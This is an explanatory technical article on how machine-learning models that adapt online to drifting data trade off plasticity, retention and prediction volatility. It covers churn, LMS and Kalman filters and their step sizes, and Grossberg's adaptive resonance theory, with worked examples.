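# Stability, plasticity and volatility in models that adapt online to drifting data

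## What online adaptation is, and how stability and volatility are measured

Online adaptation means updating a machine-learning model with data that arrive while it is in use. Engineers use it when what they want to predict keeps changing, as electricity demand, fraud and spam do. An adapting model can follow such changes, but its predictions may swing from one update to the next, and it may get worse at cases it used to get right.

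EDF, France's main electricity provider, forecasts demand with generalised additive models, which add up smooth curves for temperature, time of year and other inputs, along with terms for the demand of the previous day and week. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, trained such a model on data from 2012 to August 2019 and then left it fixed. Its forecasts were off by 1.39% on average until mid-March 2020, and by 4.83% in the first month of the lockdown. Demand on every day had come to resemble Saturday demand, and the model, fitted to nearly eight years of ordinary weeks, kept forecasting too much demand.

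The three researchers then let the model adapt by keeping its curves and giving each one an adjustable multiplier. Whenever the true demand came in, a Kalman filter, a standard rule for revising an estimate as measurements arrive, shifted the multipliers in proportion to the latest forecast error. This version was off by 3.66% in the first month and by 1.89% from then until early June, a period in which the fixed model was off by 3.12%. A variant given the date of the lockdown, so that it could make one large correction, was off by 2.73% and 1.62%. All these forecasts used measured temperatures, so a control room working from weather forecasts would have done somewhat worse. Obst and colleagues say that every adaptive method has to trade a quick reaction to change against good performance in calm periods. Their own filter lost no visible accuracy in the calm months, when its error of 1.26%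 was slightly below the fixed model's, but a filter set to react much faster would have lost some.

A frozen model keeps the parameters it had at launch. Under periodic retraining, engineers occasionally replace the frozen model with one fitted to more recent data. Online adaptation in the strict sense builds each version from the previous version and the newest example or small batch, without storing the whole past. *Recent trends in streaming data analysis* (Bifet, Hammer and Schleif, 2019) defines online learning this way. Real systems often mix the approaches. The fraud-scoring company Sift Science ran models that learned online and also retrained them frequently, because online updates alone did not capture the full structure of new fraud patterns.

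The best retraining policy depends on what an update costs. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compared never retraining, retraining on a schedule and retraining whenever a detector signals a change, on 13 data streams. It also introduced a more cautious policy, which could alert a person or go back to the previous model as well as retrain. When retraining cost little, the policies that retrained most did best. When it cost more, the cautious policy beat all three others, but on only four streams, and only within a limited range of costs on each.

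### How the data change

Drift is a change over time in the data a model meets, or in the relation between inputs and answers. Write X for an input, such as an email, and Y for the right answer, such as "spam". The probability of meeting a given pair splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, classifies drift by what changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the correct answer to any given input stays the same. In label shift, the frequencies of the answers, P(Y), change, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and answers, P(Y | X), changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer.

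A spam filter can face all these kinds of drift. Senders change how they write, and AI now generates over 51 percent of spam emails, according to the university news report *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025). The share of spam in the mail may rise from a third to a half, which makes a cut-off chosen for the old share less suitable. A subscriber may tire of a newsletter and start marking it as spam, though its wording hasn't changed. One event can also cause several kinds of drift at once. If a filter treats polished prose as a sign of an honest sender, machine-written spam changes both the inputs and what polish indicates about the sender.

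The kinds of drift differ in how soon an operator can notice them. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists drift in the inputs as visible without any labels (the true answers, which often come late), drift in label frequencies as partly visible, and drift in the relation between inputs and labels as invisible until labels arrive. The lockdown drift was largely of the invisible kind. The model's inputs for a cold Tuesday in March were much the same as for any other, and the change showed only in the metered demand.

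A more important distinction for a model that should keep what it knows is whether the old answers are still right. In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) call drift virtual when new kinds of input appear but the correct answer for every earlier input stays the same, and real when the correct answer changes for some earlier inputs. A good model adds to its knowledge without losing any under virtual drift, but has to give some up under real drift.

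Drift can be sudden, like the lockdown. It can be gradual, with the old and new patterns coexisting while the new one slowly takes over, or incremental, with the pattern itself moving through intermediate stages. It can also recur. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) gives the example of public transport, whose use follows one pattern in the working week and another at weekends. Sudden drift causes a sharp change in the error rate, whereas slow drift can stay below a detector's threshold for a long time.

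Before any of this, someone has to decide whether a change in the data is drift. Bifet and colleagues call this problem essentially ill-posed, since the data alone do not settle whether a change has a cause worth following or is noise to ignore. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that corrupted inputs, such as those from a broken sensor, can be indistinguishable from real drift for a detector that monitors the error rate. Adapting to them is a mistake, because the relation the model should learn has not changed.

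### Plasticity, retention and volatility

Three properties describe how a model handles drift, and each needs its own test. Plasticity is the model's ability to learn from new data. Retention is the accuracy it keeps on earlier data after updates, and forgetting is the accuracy it loses. Volatility is how much its predictions change from one update to the next.

Performance on the current stream is usually measured by test-then-train evaluation, also known as prequential evaluation. The model makes a prediction for each new example, the prediction is scored once the label is known, and only then does the model train on that example. No data need to be set aside for testing. The running average accuracy falls when the data drifts and rises as the model adapts. Cossu and colleagues average over the latest 1,000 examples and restart the window after each drift, because otherwise correct predictions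 from before the drift would hide the errors after it. If labels arrive τ examples late, the accuracy score at time t covers only examples up to t − τ, so it cannot show a more recent drop.

Lag is the error that arises because a model has not yet caught up with a change, and one way to measure it is to time the recovery. This is hard on a real stream, since nobody knows exactly when the drift began or how well the model could have done without it. In *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, Shaker and Hüllermeier therefore build the drift themselves. They take two streams that do not drift, A and B, and mix them into a third, C, which changes from A to B at a chosen time and speed. They then run the same learning method on all three. Recovery begins when accuracy on C falls below 95% of accuracy on A and ends when it returns to 95% of accuracy on B. Its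 duration is that interval divided by the length of the stream. They also record the maximum performance loss, which is the largest relative drop in accuracy. If the method scores 80% on both A and B and falls to 60% on C, the loss is 20/80, or a quarter. *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift*, a 2026 paper, still uses this approach and reports recovery times of between 1 and 47 chunks of data for the streams and methods it compares.

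To measure retention, testers set aside some examples from each period, never train the model on them, and test it on them again after later updates. Let a(i, j) be the accuracy on the test examples from period i after the model has learned from every period up to and including j. The backward transfer for period i is a(i, j) − a(i, i), and a negative value means forgetting. If a model scores 90% on the January test set at the end of January and 70% on the same set in June, its backward transfer for January is −20 points.

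These two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Cossu and colleagues trained small classifiers on a stream of handwritten digits, two digits at a time, always with the question whether the digit was odd or even. They scored them with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A neural network that simply trained on whatever came next did well on test-then-train. On held-out digits from all periods so far it averaged 0.46, with a backward transfer of −0.77. A copy of the network that also rehearsed some stored examples did slightly worse on the current stream but averaged 0.94 on the held-out digits, with a backward transfer of −0.04. (The task was easier than a live stream would be. A separate program, fitted beforehand to the whole dataset, had already boiled each image down to 30 numbers.)

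Then the researchers changed the question from one period to the next: odd or even, above four or not, a multiple of three or not, and so on. This time all four methods ended between 0.24 and 0.27 on the held-out sets. Rehearsal even interfered with learning the current question, because the stored examples still had the answers to earlier ones. Here, though, a model that has adapted properly should fail the old test sets, because their answers are no longer right, so held-out earlier data measure a loss only as long as the old answers still apply.

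### How much the predictions must change

Neither test measures volatility, because both count how many answers are right, not which ones. Suppose a spam filter sorts 1,000 emails and gets 900 right. After an update it again gets 900 right, but its 100 mistakes are all on different emails. Its accuracy is unchanged, but it now puts 200 of the emails in a different folder.

The standard measure for classifiers is churn, the share of examples on which two versions of a model predict different classes. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defined it. Churn needs no labels, so anyone who can run both versions on the same inputs can compute it. But it misses changes that don't cross the cut-off between classes, such as a fraud score that rises from 10 to 40 and is still below the cut-off. For forecasts of quantities, such as electricity demand, the natural counterpart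 is the average size of the change between the two versions' forecasts.

Churn can be large even when the data does not drift. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained the same network repeatedly on the same images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying only chance elements such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Each run reached about 76% accuracy, but any two runs disagreed on about 15% of the test images. On a smaller task, they fixed every source of chance they could control, and runs on graphics processors still disagreed on 3.7% of the images because the hardware does not add numbers in exactly the same way each time.

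Accuracy does, however, set limits on churn. Test an old and a new version on the same examples, and let

- w be the share that only the new version gets right (wins),
- l the share that only the old version gets right (losses),
- b the share that both get wrong, and d the part of b where they give different wrong answers.

The predictions differ on every win, every loss and every example counted in d, so churn = w + l + d. Accuracy changes by w − l, because examples that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the change. Since w + l is at least |w − l|, churn is at least the absolute change in accuracy. The old version's error rate is w + b and the new version's is l + b, which add up to w + l + 2b. Since d is no larger than b, churn is at most this sum.

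Take a model that was right on 70% of the examples before an update and on 75% after it. The error rates are 30% and 25%, and churn lies between 5% and 55%. With two classes (so that two wrong answers are always the same answer), 100 examples might divide up as follows:

| | Least churn | A middle case | Most churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Only the old version right | 0 | 10 | 25 |
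| Only the new version right | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Both versions wrong | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| Churn | 5 | 25 | 55 |
| Unnecessary churn | 0 | 20 | 50 |

In all three columns, accuracy rises from 70 to 75 right answers, which requires at least five changed predictions. Those five changes are the adaptation, and any churn beyond them is unnecessary. With two classes, unnecessary churn equals twice the smaller of wins and losses. "Unnecessary" here means only that the same rise in accuracy is arithmetically possible without the extra changes. A small model may be unable to gain 15 cases without losing 10 others, and experiments are needed to find out whether a different way of training could have avoided those losses. Methods for reducing churn try to avoid them.

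Under drift, an update's gain must be measured by scoring the old and new versions on the same current examples, with their current answers. If the old model scored 80% at launch but scores 70% on today's data, an update that scores 75% on today's data is a gain of five points. Comparing that 75% with the launch score would instead show a five-point loss and make a useful update look harmful.

The word "stable" has two meanings in this field, and the limits show how they are related. In work on forgetting, a stable model keeps its accuracy on earlier data, while in work on churn, a stable model is one whose predictions do not change. Accuracy can stay the same while predictions change, as with the spam filter above. But a model cannot lose accuracy on an earlier test set without changing its predictions there, and a loss of 20 points means that at least 20% of them changed. The loss may still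 be hard to spot from one update to the next, since fifty updates that each change 1% of the predictions can together lower accuracy from 90% to 40%.

### Who pays for volatility

When an update changes a model's answers, the people who relied on the old ones are harmed first. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a lender whose updated model rejects applicants the old one would have approved, and a clinical model whose update changes a patient's treatment. The new model may be better on average in both cases, but it may now wrongly reject an applicant whose finances are the same as last month.

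Changing a model can also cause problems for systems that use its output. Sift Science gives online events a risk score from 0 to 100, and its customers choose a cut-off above which they block a transaction or send it to a reviewer. *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* (Dadok, 2018) describes how a new model that is better at separating fraud from legitimate transactions can still disrupt a customer, because its scores are distributed differently. If the share of traffic sent to review rises by one percentage point, reviewers have 5% more work if the share was 20%, but three times the work if it was 0.5%. The customer's cut-off was right for the old scores, so someone has to find a new one.

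The third group is the people who must judge whether an update helped, which they do by labelling examples on which the two versions disagree and counting the new version's wins. Cormier and colleagues give the example of a rise in accuracy from 90% to 91%, where churn can be anything from 1% to 19%. At 1% churn, every changed prediction is a win, and ten labels are enough to show an improvement at the usual 5% level of significance. At 19%, only 10 in 19 changed predictions are wins, and the evaluators need almost 1,000 labels to be confident of the same gain. A fixed test set doesn't solve this problem, because an update that changes 0.1% of predictions changes only ten in a set of 10,000, and nine of those would have to be wins to show an improvement. If the model updates every hour, the version under test may have been replaced before the labels are ready.

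## Adaptive filters, from 1960: why faster tracking makes noisier predictions

Engineers working on antennas, telephone lines and control systems faced the tradeoff between quick reaction and steady predictions long before spam filters were deployed. For simple models, they could calculate it exactly. An adaptive filter predicts a signal as a weighted sum of measurements and corrects the weights each time the true value arrives. The usual correction rule goes back to "Adaptive Switching Circuits", an August 1960 paper by Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff. Stanford's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* lists later work on adaptive antennas (1967), noise cancelling (1975) and recording fetal heartbeats (1979).

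Engineers call the rule least mean squares, or LMS. With inputs x, weights w and true value y, it is

new w = w + μ · x · (y − w·x)

The term in brackets is the error of the latest prediction. Each weight moves in proportion to that error and to its own input, and μ is the step size. *Adaptive algorithms for low-latency cancellation of seismic Newtonian-noise* (2024), which deals with disturbances from ground vibrations at the Virgo gravitational-wave detector in Italy, explains why the rule is still popular. Exact descent towards the best weights would need fresh averages of the signal at every step, which takes too long, so LMS uses only the newest measurement. The weights converge only if μ is below 2/λ, where λ measures the strength of the input in its strongest direction. Above that limit, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove.

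When a filter updates its weights using only the newest measurement, the random error in that measurement keeps the weights moving even when they are nearly right, as *Asynchronous adaptive networks* (2015) points out. If the true weights were constant, an engineer could shrink the step size towards zero and the random errors would average out. A filter that has to track changing true weights needs a step size that stays above zero, so its own weights never settle.

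### Noise and lag in a single moving number

Widrow, McCool and colleagues (1976), in *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter*, measured how far the error of an LMS filter exceeds that of the best possible weights. They split the excess into noise from the updates, which is proportional to the speed of adaptation, and lag behind the moving best weights, which is inversely proportional to that speed. The sum is smallest at the speed that makes the two parts equal.

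The simplest case, a filter that tracks a single number, shows where both parts come from. Let θ be the true value, such as the normal demand for electricity at a certain hour. At each update the truth takes a random step u with variance q, and the observation y contains an error v with variance r. The estimate m moves a fraction a of the way towards the observation:

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + u(t)

y(t) = θ(t) + v(t)

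m(t) = m(t−1) + a · [y(t) − m(t−1)]

This is LMS with one input that always equals 1, so a is the step size. Write e(t) = θ(t) − m(t) for the error that remains after an update. Just before the update, the gap between truth and estimate is e(t−1) + u(t). The update closes a fraction a of the gap and also lets in a fraction a of the observation error:

e(t) = (1−a) · [e(t−1) + u(t)] − a · v(t)

The three random terms on the right are independent, so their variances add. After many updates the error's variance settles at a constant P, which must satisfy P = (1−a)²(P + q) + a²r. Solving for P gives

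P = [(1−a)² q + a² r] / [a(2−a)]

The term with q is the lag and the term with r is the noise. The estimate itself moves by s(t) = a · [e(t−1) + u(t) + v(t)], so its steps have variance

S = a² (P + q + r)

The square root of S is the typical size of a step in the prediction, so it measures volatility directly. The example uses r = 1 and q = 0.01, so an observation is typically off by 1 while the truth typically moves by 0.1. The share of a sudden jump that remains uncorrected after n updates is (1−a)ⁿ, which gives the last column (figures are rounded).

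| Step size a | Lag part of error | Noise part of error | Total error P | Typical step of the prediction | Updates to absorb half of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.243 | 0.010 | 0.253 | 0.02 | 34 |
| 0.05 | 0.093 | 0.026 | 0.118 | 0.05 | 14 |
| 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.333 | 0.337 | 0.58 | 1 |

The prediction error is smallest when a is near 0.095. With a = 0.5, the prediction absorbs half of a jump at once, but in calm periods it moves nearly six times as far per update as the truth does, and its error is more than three times the minimum. With a = 0.02, the prediction hardly moves, and almost all its error comes from lag.

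Compared with the best step size, a step size of 0.05 cuts the typical change in the prediction almost in half and raises the error by about a quarter. An operator would barely notice the extra error, having only noisy observations to score the forecasts against. The average squared miss against the next observation is P + q + r, which rises from 1.105 to 1.128, or 2%. Near the optimum, a steadier prediction is only slightly less accurate. At still smaller step sizes it loses much more accuracy, and the loss is largest just after a jump.

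The estimate is also a weighted average of all past observations, where an observation k updates old has weight a(1−a)ᵏ. Choosing the value of a is therefore the same kind of decision as choosing a window of past data. It also arises in forecasting, when choosing the step size that adjusts the width of prediction intervals.

### How much of the movement is useful

At the best step size, the prediction's typical step is 0.10, exactly the same as the true value's. The reason they match gives a way to separate useful movement from excess movement.

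An update divides the gap before it, e(t−1) + u(t), into the step just taken and the error that is left:

e(t−1) + u(t) = s(t) + e(t)

The left side has variance P + q. The right side has variance S + P + 2C, where C is the covariance between the step and the remaining error, which is positive if the two tend to have the same sign. Cancelling P leaves

S = q − 2C

This holds for every step size. If C is positive, the true value tends to lie further in the direction the estimate has just moved, so the steps are too short. If C is negative, the estimate tends to overshoot. In either case a different step size would reduce the error, so at the best step size C is zero and S equals q.

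With a = 0.5, S is 0.337, of which 0.01 matches the movement of the true value and 0.327 is overshoot that later updates reverse. In a numerical forecast, this overshoot is the counterpart of unnecessary churn. With a = 0.02, S is only 0.0005, a twentieth of the amount that would match the true value's movement.

The three step sizes differ much less over long stretches. In 1,000 updates the truth typically moves by about 3.2, and predictions with a = 0.02, 0.095 and 0.5 all move by 3.1 to 3.3, because none can drift far from the truth. A large step size adds back-and-forth movement along the way.

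At the best step size, the prediction's steps have the same variance as the truth's steps. But about 90% of the variance of a prediction step comes from the error in the newest observation, because one observation is not enough to tell whether the truth has moved or the measurement was off. The prediction's step and the truth's step in the same update have a correlation of only 0.095. So nobody can label a single change in the forecast useful or wasted, and the calculation applies only to the total.

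An operator can estimate C without knowing the true value, because in this model C equals a times the covariance between successive forecast misses. Misses that tend to alternate between too high and too low mean the step size is too large, and runs of misses in the same direction mean it is too small. The correlation between successive misses is −0.24 at a = 0.5, +0.19 at a = 0.02, and zero at the best step size.

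### The best step size

Setting C to zero gives a²r = q(1−a), whose positive solution is

a = [√(q² + 4qr) − q] / (2r)

With the numbers above, a is 0.0951. When the truth moves much less than the observations vary, a is close to √(q/r), which is 0.1 here. The best step size depends only on the ratio of drift to noise, so it stays the same if both double.

Most models have many weights. Suppose there are M of them, each input has variance σ², and each true weight takes random steps of variance q. For small steps, the excess error is approximately

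M · (μσ²r/2 + q/(2μ))

*A Variable Step Sizes Frequency Offsets-Compensated Least Mean Squares Algorithm* (Pärlin, Byman and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for radio receivers, has the same two terms in its error formula. The excess error is smallest when the terms are equal, at a step size of μ = √(q/r)/σ, where it is Mσ√(qr). With σ = 1, r = 1 and q = 0.0001, the best step size is 0.01, and the excess error is 0.1 for ten weights and 0.2 for twenty. Each extra drifting weight adds error because the filter has to correct all the weights from one observed error. The formula fails for large steps, where noise grows faster than the formula predicts and the filter can become unstable.

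### Letting the data set the step size

To use these formulas, someone has to supply q and r. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman also published in 1960, uses them to compute a new step size at each update. It keeps a running value for the variance of its own error, P, and sets

K(t) = [P(t−1) + q] / [P(t−1) + q + r]

P(t) = [1 − K(t)] · [P(t−1) + q]

K, the Kalman gain, has the same role as a. If the filter starts with no information about the truth, the first gain is 1, since the first observation is all it has. In the example, the next two gains are 0.50 and 0.34, the tenth is 0.13, the twentieth is 0.099, and the gain settles at 0.095. The Kalman filter therefore learns fast at the start and ends as the best constant-step filter. But the gain depends only on q, r and the number of updates, not on the size of the forecast errors, so it stays at 0.095 after a sudden jump. That is why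 it helped Obst and colleagues to give their filter the date of the lockdown.

A full Kalman filter must store an uncertainty for each pair of weights, which takes a lot of memory when there are many. *A Probabilistic Least-Mean-Squares Filter* (Fernández-Bes, Elvira and Van Vaerenbergh, 2015) replaces all of these with one number, which turns the Kalman filter into LMS with a step size that the filter computes itself. On a radio channel measured indoors, its error was −28.36 decibels (lower is better), about the same as the −28.45 of ordinary LMS with a constant step. Both beat a method that needs more computation, which reached −25.97. But the researchers picked the parameter values that gave the lowest steady error, which an operator cannot do in advance, so the test shows only that a well-chosen constant step is hard to beat on such a channel.

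Other methods use the incoming data to adjust the step size. *Dynamic variable step size LMS adaptation algorithms* (Airimitoaie, Vau and colleagues, 2024) traces the first of these, normalised LMS, to 1967. Normalised LMS divides the step size by the power of the current inputs, so that a strong signal does not cause too large a correction. It adjusts for changes in the inputs but not for drift in the relation between inputs and answers.

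Pärlin and colleagues use a rule that does respond to the size of recent errors, σ_e. It compares σ_e with the known size of the measurement noise, σ_v, and moves a fraction 1 − σ_v/σ_e of the way towards the newest observation. Errors no larger than the noise give no movement, and errors twice as large give a fraction of one half. In the worked example the fraction would settle near 0.055. The error would be 17% above the minimum and the typical step about 40% smaller than at the best step size, so the rule gives up some accuracy for steadier predictions. Its weakness is that it assumes the noise level is known. If the measurements become noisier, the errors grow, and the rule takes larger steps when it should take smaller ones.

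Another approach is to run several filters with different step sizes and combine their predictions, weighting each by its past accuracy. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) proves that the combination's error is at most that of its best filter plus a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of the number of filters. Scoring the filters requires additional unbiased observations of the truth, which may be hard to obtain.

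A single step size also works poorly when some weights drift and others do not. IDBD (Sutton, 1992) gives each weight its own step size, in effect raising it when successive corrections to that weight point the same way and lowering it when they reverse. Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, tested it on a task with 20 weights, of which 15 were always zero and 5 were either 1 or −1. Every 20 steps, one of those 5 changed sign. The mean squared error was 5.12 with one constant step size and 2.94 with IDBD. Unpredictable observation noise accounted for 1 of each figure, so the remaining error fell from 4.1 to 1.9. IDBD had gradually driven the step sizes of the irrelevant weights towards zero, so they stopped adding noise to the predictions.

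The three researchers also let each weight learn how fast to decay towards zero, which lowered the error further, to 2.65. They note that the task suits IDBD because earlier researchers had used it to argue for adapting step sizes. Common optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp also give each weight its own step size, but by rescaling gradients to a similar size. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) shows on simple problems that this can move step sizes away from better values, while IDBD consistently improves them.

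### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the truth drifts randomly at a steady rate, that observation errors are independent and average zero, and that the model is linear. Any of these assumptions can fail in a deployed system, and the best step size then changes.

Drift in a constant direction causes more lag than random drift, because its steps add up instead of partly cancelling. Suppose the true value rises by exactly 0.1 at each update, which was the typical size of its random steps. The estimate then trails by a constant (1−a) · 0.1/a. With a = 0.095 that is 0.95, and the total mean squared error is 0.96, ten times what it was under random drift. The best step size rises to about 0.28, where the error is still 0.23. *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners* (Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed, 2020) derives the general pattern: for small step sizes μ, the lag term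 grows as 1/μ when drift has no direction and as 1/μ² when it has one. Khodadadian assumes nothing about the direction of the drift and obtains a best step size that follows a cube root instead of a square root. In the notation used here it is (2q/r)^(1/3), or 0.27 with these numbers.

A model can follow a trend by taking larger steps or by estimating the trend itself. For example, Pärlin and colleagues' radio method estimates the steady mismatch between the clocks of a transmitter and a receiver, because ordinary adaptive filters handle it poorly.

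For a single drifting number with Gaussian noise, and within a certain range of drift, Khodadadian proves that no method can beat a well-chosen constant step by more than a fixed factor in the worst case. This holds even for methods that wait for all the observations before estimating anything. The theorem establishes how the smallest possible error scales with noise and drift, but its upper and lower bounds are 8,192 times apart, so it leaves open whether a better method could halve the constant step's error.

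A large step size helps only briefly after a sudden jump, so it is better to raise the step size after a jump and then lower it again. After a jump of 5, the squared errors that the jump causes add up to about 113 with a = 0.095 and to 8 with a = 0.5. But the larger step size adds 0.24 to the squared error per update in calm periods, so keeping it permanently reduces the total error only if such jumps come more often than about once in 430 updates. *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift* (Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues, 2023) derives the best schedule for online linear regression and finds that the best step sizes typically increase when the data shift. For neural networks, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) proposes raising the learning rate on a fixed schedule or whenever a detector finds a change in the loss. A false alarm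 from the detector then causes a burst of volatility with no benefit.

Observation errors can also persist from one update to the next, as when a meter reads high for a whole day. Averaging then removes less of the noise. Under Khodadadian's formulas, a correlation of 0.5 between successive errors makes the best step size about 30% smaller and roughly doubles the bound on the error. The test based on successive misses also becomes unreliable, because persistent errors produce runs of misses in one direction, just as lag does. Raising the step size in response would make the predictions worse.

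Rare, very large errors are a separate problem, because LMS moves its estimate in proportion to the error. Sayin, Vanli and Kozat (2013), in *A Novel Family of Adaptive Filtering Algorithms Based on The Logarithmic Cost*, divide the correction by one plus the size of the error. An error of 100 then moves the estimate by almost the step size a, where LMS would move it by 100a. However, the filter also needs many updates to follow a real jump of 100.

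Labels that are consistently wrong in one direction do more damage than noisy labels, because averaging doesn't remove the error. If every observation is too high by b, the estimate settles too high by b at every step size, and a larger step size gets it there sooner. The forecasts can still look steady and accurate when compared with the faulty labels. The formulas therefore don't protect a model that learns from its own guesses, which may all be wrong in the same direction.

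Part of the theory extends to nonlinear models. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) shows that, when the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum that moves, stochastic gradient descent (the general form of LMS) ends with an error that has a noise term and a drift term, and no step size removes both. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, extend the analysis to momentum, a common addition that carries part of the previous corrections into the next one. Momentum smooths out noise, but under drift the old corrections point to where the minimum used to be. The added error grows without limit as the share carried over approaches 1, and no tuning can avoid it when drift dominates noise. In their experiments on regressions and a small neural network, more drift or more momentum reliably made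 tracking worse.

Airimitoaie and colleagues view a related technique more favourably. They filter the corrections so that slowly varying ones count for more, as momentum does, and report much faster adaptation on a test bench that cancels noise in a duct. Their view probably differs because, after a single change in the noise source, the corrections point the same way until the adaptive filter catches up, so amplifying them helps, whereas corrections go out of date if the target keeps moving.

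Methods from filter theory can still be applied to the last layer of a deep network. The network's loss does not have a single bowl-shaped minimum, but the last layer is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute. Ramesh and colleagues applied their learned decay to the last layer of a network that classified handwritten characters into 47 classes while the labels were shuffled every 2,500 images. Average accuracy over the stream was 80.7%. A fixed decay on the same layer reached 80.1% at its best setting but did much worse at others, so the main benefit of learning the rates was avoiding a trial-and-error search for that setting.

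## The stability-plasticity dilemma in neural networks, 1976 to 1990

An adaptive filter has one set of weights and follows one signal, so its designer mainly has to decide how fast the weights should change. A system that learns to recognise many kinds of things must also let each input change some of its memories while leaving the rest alone. Stephen Grossberg, who built mathematical models of the brain at Boston University, called this the stability-plasticity dilemma. In *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, Grossberg (1984) asked how a system achieves "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". It should resist changes in its surroundings that do not affect its success, and adapt rapidly to those that do.

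One of Grossberg's examples was reaching for objects. An adult's reaching seems settled, but people who put on prisms that invert their view soon adapt to them. The ability to learn was there all along, so something must have kept it from responding to every passing signal. Grossberg argued that individual cells cannot select which signals to learn from, because they cannot detect whether the system as a whole has succeeded or failed. The LMS filter does not select among signals either, since a smaller step size weakens its response to both noise and real change.

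The dilemma is broader than the filter's problem of handling noise. A filter's observations all concern the same quantity, but a recognition system must also decide which memory, if any, an input belongs to.

Grossberg started from a network that sorts inputs into categories without labels. Each category has its own weights, and the category that responds most strongly to an input wins and moves its weights towards that input. According to the summary in Carpenter and Grossberg (1993), *Normal and Amnesic Learning, Recognition, and Memory by a Neural Model*, he proved in 1976 that the categories settle down if the inputs are few compared with the categories available, but that learning becomes unstable under arbitrary inputs. The winner learns even when it fits the input badly, so a run of unfamiliar inputs can drag its weights away from what it used to represent. Gradually switching off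 learning is only a partial cure, because the network can then no longer adapt to new inputs, just as a filter cannot track a moving target once its step size has shrunk to zero.

### Adaptive resonance: a check before learning

In adaptive resonance theory (ART), a unit that wins the competition to represent an input must pass a check before it learns from that input. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, dates the theory to 1976 and the term "stability-plasticity dilemma" to 1980. He and Gail Carpenter developed the theory into working networks, and Carpenter and Grossberg (1993), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, describe how one of these networks handles an input.

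The input activates a set of features, which send signals to the categories. The category with the strongest signal wins, as before, but winning now only makes it a proposal. Each category has a stored pattern, made up of the features that its earlier members had in common. The network compares the winner's stored pattern with the input and keeps active only the features that appear in both. A threshold called vigilance, written ρ, decides whether the match is good enough. Grossberg (2000), in another article called *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, defines the test as a ratio, which for yes-or-no features is

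(features in both the input and the stored pattern) / (features in the input) ≥ ρ

If the match passes, the category and the matched features keep reinforcing each other. This is the "resonance" in the name, and the network learns only in this state, by removing unmatched features from the stored pattern. If the match fails, the network suppresses the category until the input ends and tries the next strongest one. If every existing category fails, the network assigns the input to an unused category and stores the input's features as its pattern.

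Suppose three emails each have four of six possible features. All come from an unknown sender and contain a link. Email A also offers a prize and demands an urgent reply, B offers a prize and mentions an invoice, and C mentions an invoice and has an attachment. A and B share three features, as do B and C, but A and C share only two.

| Vigilance | Order of arrival | Resulting categories | Stored patterns |
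|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A, B, C | A, B and C together | sender, link |
| 0.7 | A, B, C | A with B; C alone | sender, link, prize; all four features of C |
| 0.7 | C, B, A | C with B; A alone | sender, link, invoice; all four features of A |
| 0.9 | any | A; B; C | all four features of each |

At a vigilance of 0.5, email A starts a category and B joins it with a match of 3/4, which removes "urgent" from the stored pattern. Two of C's four features then match the pattern, which is just enough for C to join, and the pattern shrinks to the sender and the link. At 0.9, a match of 3/4 is too low, so each email gets its own category. Showing the emails to the network again doesn't change any row.

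Because the test is a ratio, the same difference can count as signal in one setting and noise in another. In a conference paper also called *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, Carpenter and Grossberg (1986) take two three-feature patterns that differ in one feature, then add the same 28 features to both. The match rises from 2/3 to 30/31, so a vigilance of 0.9 would separate the short patterns and merge the long ones.

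### What the check protects, and its price

A colleague might now send an urgent email with an attachment and none of the other features. In the first row of the table, this email shares nothing with the stored pattern, so the network creates a new category and leaves the existing one unchanged. A poor match never changes a stored pattern. A good match can only remove features from it, so a pattern that starts with four features can change at most three times, and learning therefore settles down. Carpenter and Grossberg proved that this happens for any sequence of inputs, and that learning can become unstable without the matching rule. Once learning has settled, the network is stable in both senses, since it keeps its old categories and always sends a familiar input straight to the same category.

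The protection has limits. In the first row the category survives, but its pattern has lost half of what was in email A. Categories also multiply when vigilance is high. If each distinct input needs its own category, six features can require up to 63 categories, and thirty features over a billion. Grossberg warns of a combinatorial explosion if a system stores every experience separately. Once the network has used up its spare categories, it cannot store an input that matches none of them.

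The two middle rows of the table show another drawback. Both use the same emails and threshold, but B is grouped with A or with C depending on which came first, and further training never corrects it. Two copies of the network that saw the same data in a different order could therefore disagree permanently.

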